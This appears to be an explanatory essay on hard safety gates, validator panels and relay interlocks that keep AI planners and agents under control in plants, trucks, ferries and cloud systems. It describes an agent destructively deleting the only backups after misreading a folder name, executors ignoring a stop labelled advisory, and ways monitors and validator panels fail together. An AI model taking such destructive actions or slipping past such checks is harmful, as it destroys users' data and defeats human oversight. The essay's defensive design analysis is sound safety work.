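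The main measurement of the rules engine comes from the team's earlier work on airflow simulation. Across 312 aircraft surfaces, the full system's computer-generated grids captured 98% of the thin layer of air next to the surface, compared with 85% without the symbolic rules. Removing either of two learned parts reduced the share captured by more, 23 and 18 points. These results are good evidence that the rules improve the grids, but little evidence of how often the rules would stop a dangerous action.

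In GURU's simulated aircraft teams, further training raised the share of successful runs from 56.1% to 69.5%, but it also raised the share with a collision from 2.1% to 3.9%. The rules checked whether a tactic was allowed, for example whether enough aircraft were still flying and in radio contact, but they did not enforce separation between aircraft. Separation was one of several cost terms that the controller could trade against each other. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this and propose to make separation a hard limit. For a small nuclear reactor, they also plan a gate that would test each control action in about 100 physics simulations before letting it through, but so far they have only designed it.

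Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply hard limits to advice about industrial plants. Their program evaluates advice offline and does not control anything. Each piece of advice must pass five gates:

1. The record is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is current and fits the state of the plant.
3. The advice deals with the hazard that matters.
4. The adviser has the authority to propose the action, and the procedure allows it.
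5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

ADMITBench gives no score to advice that fails any gate. It scores other advice by adding up weighted marks for quality, with 0.20 of the total for whether the adviser had the authority to give it, which the fourth gate also checks. Without that gate, advice that was perfect except for the adviser's lack of authority would score 0.80 out of 1 and might outrank a cautious but permitted action. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as proper actions, so a model can pass without proposing a repair.

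The authority rule resembles the F-8's one-way switching. An adviser's authority can shrink during an incident, for example if a sensor becomes unreliable, but a request for more authority in the model's output cannot expand it. The August 2026 release includes profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column but no results for any model. Misra and colleagues warn that a verdict is only as good as the plant profile, which people have to write.

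He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a gate for agents that manage cloud computers. In one of their examples, an agent has to free disk space and finds a folder called "backups/active". It takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and deletes the folder, which held the only usable copies. The command was correctly written and the agent had permission to run it, so ordinary access controls would have let it through. Their gate works like this:

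1. The agent submits the proposed change in a fixed format, with its evidence.
2. The system estimates how much harm the change could do and picks two, four or seven validator models, more for riskier changes. The validators can read data but cannot change anything.
3. Each validator signs its vote. The signature also covers the exact proposal, the evidence and a number that rises whenever the system changes.
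4. The gate works out again which validators should have voted, then checks the signatures, the number and the voting rule. Some specialists, such as a backup reviewer, can veto.
5. If everything matches, the gate makes the change. No agent can make it directly.

The number acts as a fencing token, because the gate refuses an approval that validators gave for an earlier state. He and Yu claim only that no change happens without a valid approval, provided that every change has to go through the gate and its keys are secure. Whether an approved change is safe remains a matter of probability.

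| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. Copies of one model were no better than a single agent, as one would expect from the β model of shared failures. Part of the difference between the panels may come from better models rather than variety, because the one-model panel used a compact model throughout, while the mixed panel could include stronger ones. He and Yu also simulated validators that increasingly fail together, and the mixed panel's unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% to 8.4%. All the scenarios were synthetic, and none involved physical plant.

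### Three controllers and three enable lines

All three systems enforce their rules in software. To see how much a circuit could take over, suppose a driverless warehouse truck has two AI planners, A and B, and a stop controller, S, that only brakes smoothly to a halt. Each has an enable line, a relay-switched wire that must carry current before its commands can reach the motor and steering.

Three lines give 2³ = 8 combinations. At most one line may be live, so the circuit permits only four: none, A, B and S. The circuit feeds each relay through contacts on the other two, which close only when those relays have dropped out. Relay B cannot come on until relay A has dropped out, so all three lines are off during every change, just as all signals at a railway junction are at stop during every change of route.

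This does not yet control the direction of a handover. All-off looks the same whether A or S was in charge a moment earlier, so the circuit needs a memory. Each planner therefore has a permit, p for A and q for B, and a relay that holds itself on through its own contact keeps each permit. Once that relay drops, only a person turning a key on the truck can bring it back. The lines then follow these rules:

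A = p

B = q and not p

S = not p and not q

| Permits held | Live line | What can happen automatically |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | A | B takes over if A loses its permit |
| p only | A | S takes over if A loses its permit |
| q only | B | S takes over if B loses its permit |
| Neither | S | No planner can take over |

Of the six possible changes from one controller to another, three can happen automatically (A to B, A to S and B to S), and the reverse three need the key. So the truck can make at most two automatic handovers before somebody has to walk up to it, and the planners cannot pass control back and forth.

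If the power fails, all the lines go dead, including the stop controller's, so the truck also needs spring brakes that stay released while any line is live. But the relays might take 50 milliseconds to change over, and the brakes would then engage at every handover. A capacitor that keeps them released for 100 milliseconds prevents this. At 2 m/s the truck rolls 10 cm during the 50 milliseconds with no controller in command, which is tolerable in a warehouse.

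### Four faults

Each planner keeps its permit only while it keeps switching an output between 0 and 1, as in the Westinghouse railway interlocking. If planner A freezes, its permit p drops and B takes over, without anything having to diagnose the fault. If B freezes while waiting, its permit q drops, which a lamp can indicate, and control will pass straight to S if A then fails.

The circuit handles this fault best, but B still needs the truck's destination and the reason for the trip. Suppose A had stopped because someone was working in the next aisle, and had described the wait as a precaution in its last note to B. B may then drive on, as Sun and colleagues' executors did. It would be better to keep that stop out of the notes. A switch on the aisle's gate could instead cut both permits whenever the gate is open.

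If planner A misjudges the width of an aisle and heads for the racking while its output switches normally, nothing in the circuit changes. A monitor has to compare the truck's path with the racking, for example by testing whether the next state is still in the stop controller's recoverable set. The monitor can cut p, and the wiring prevents the planner from restoring it. If the monitor misses the racking, the truck hits it even though every relay is in a permitted position.

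If the contact that feeds A's line welds shut, it stays closed when p drops, even though relay A loses its current. If the relay's contacts are mechanically linked, the ones that would let B and S come on stay open. A then keeps control of the truck, and the interlock blocks the stop controller. If the contacts can move separately, S may come on while A's line is still live, so that two controllers command the same motor.

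The interlock only prevents a controller from taking over while another is connected, so this case also requires a second device. An extra contact further up the supply can cut all three lines if relay A does not drop soon after its permit does, and the springs then stop the truck. A single cause can still make both contacts fail, so at a β of 5% the pair would be at most 20 times as dependable as one.

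If planners A and B both mistake a pallet wrapped in clear film for empty space, the monitor rejects A's path, B takes over and plans the same path, and the monitor rejects that too. If each rejection takes 0.2 seconds and each changeover takes 0.05 seconds, trying B means that a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels another half metre before S begins to brake.

A designer could avoid this by making the monitor cut both permits when it detects a danger, so that B takes over only when A has frozen. The wiring change is trivial, but someone has to realise beforehand that the second planner can replace a planner that has frozen but is a poor substitute for one that is mistaken.

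### How often models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, which makes the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of exam-style answers. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four choices each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other collection covered 349 models and mostly had ten choices per question. Its figures were 42% and 13%.

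These percentages show how much a designer could learn by comparing the two models, not the chance that B is wrong when A is. In the first collection, a check for disagreement would catch only 40% of the cases in which both models are wrong, compared with 67% if their errors were random.

Buying the models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but one from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and design, so the obvious choice of the two best planners may increase the risk that both make the same mistake.

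Results on exam questions may not carry over to driving, and two planners with different sensors might share fewer errors than two language models reading the same text. But anyone who counts a second model as an independent backup should have to show that it is independent. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV at least uses two different kinds of program, pairing a learned driving program with a classical one. The stop controller in the truck differs even more from the system it backs up, because it does not plan.

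### Where stopping does harm

The enable lines work for the truck because a warehouse truck can nearly always stop. In *Tillförlitlig och säker växling mellan manuell, fjärrstyrd och autonom styrning*, a Swedish bachelor's thesis, Ryberg, Moss and colleagues (2026) needed a default for a small passenger ferry that a person on board, a person on land or an autopilot can steer. Because a ferry drifts with its motors off, their default after a critical fault is to drop the anchor, which holds the ferry without anyone steering it.

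The rest of the design uses software to do much of what the truck's relays do. A central unit transfers control only after the old station has released it and the new one has confirmed it is ready. If either fails to respond in time, the unit cancels the change and records the fault. A separate safety controller monitors the central unit and can order the anchor lowered. The tests, all in simulation, went as planned.

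Ryberg and colleagues name two weaknesses in the design. It depends entirely on the central unit, and it gets no feedback from the motors or rudder, so the unit cannot check that the old station has stopped acting on them. This is the same problem as a welded contact, but the design has no linked contacts to reveal it.

An anchor would be a poor default in water too deep for it to hold, or in the path of a larger ship. Some machines, such as aircraft and the cooling valves at Fukushima, have no good default. Neither do some computing tasks. For example, cutting off an agent halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete databases. These cases need a fallback that can competently continue the task, and a relay cannot make the fallback competent.

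### What the standards ask

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. IEC 61508 is its general standard, and ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) points out that these standards govern a system's whole life cycle and the safety argument for that particular system, and do not approve types of model. Freezing a neural network is not enough on its own to make it comply, nor would enable lines be enough for a truck.

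According to Spotorno and colleagues, the safety argument for a fallback that takes over from an AI component still has to establish how many dangerous situations the monitor covers, how long the switch takes, what the fallback can do, and whether the fallback and the AI component are independent enough. Relays make the switching time easy to measure and help with independence, but they do not improve the monitor's coverage.

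ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, directly addresses AI and functional safety. One arrangement it covers is a conventional safety function, without AI, that keeps AI-controlled equipment safe. The enable lines would be an example. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

Grosvenor and colleagues compared documents from the nuclear, aviation and space fields and drew out five common demands:

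- A validated reference, such as tested physics software, makes the final decision.
- An independent check covers every consequential action while the system runs.
- The system deals explicitly with uncertainty and with inputs unlike its training data.
- A person can always override it.
- The developers document the whole life cycle.

The list is Grosvenor and colleagues' own interpretation of the documents, and it fits the system they sell. The documents also differ in authority. They include a US nuclear regulator's study of gaps in its rules, a proposed rule for very small reactors, discussion papers and a draft aviation standard. Still, the demand for an independent check recurs across otherwise dissimilar fields. Grosvenor and colleagues add that a model's confidence in its own output cannot meet that demand, so a router or evaluator that relies on it would not count as an independent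 check.

### Separate hardware or a better specification

The argument for separate hardware is that it needs fewer assumptions. He and Yu's guarantee holds only if every change goes through their gate, the keys are secret and the gate's own program is correct. A planner whose line carries no current cannot drive the truck, whatever its program does or an attacker has instructed it to do through its input. An engineer can also test all eight combinations of the lines on a bench, which nobody can do with every possible input to a language model.

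Hardware can also block actions that involve no valve or motor, such as deleting a file. A physical write-protect switch on the backup disk would have protected the backups from the agent that misread "active". The drawback is that someone has to flip the switch by hand whenever the backups need updating.

The opposing argument is that machines now mostly carry out handovers as designed, but the designs are wrong. This seems to be what happened with the robotaxis in Wuhan. GURU's aircraft collided more often because nobody had written the rule they needed, and a gate cannot enforce a rule that does not exist. The fixed rules of He and Yu approved a third of the unsafe changes because they did not cover the circumstances that made those changes unsafe.

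For AI components, the evidence favours this second argument. Four properties of the lever frame carry over almost unchanged: only one controller acts at a time, steps follow a set order, automatic changes go in one direction, and a loss of power leads to a chosen state. The failures above came mainly from a lost field name, a stop that had become advisory, or a rule that nobody wrote, rather than from the absence of any of these properties.

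But the hardware is cheap, and a better specification does not replace it. If a machine is safe when stopped and the rule is simple enough to wire, a company has little reason to leave that rule to a program. The aisle gate, for example, takes one switch and two wires, and it works even if both planners have received a signal that the aisle is clear.
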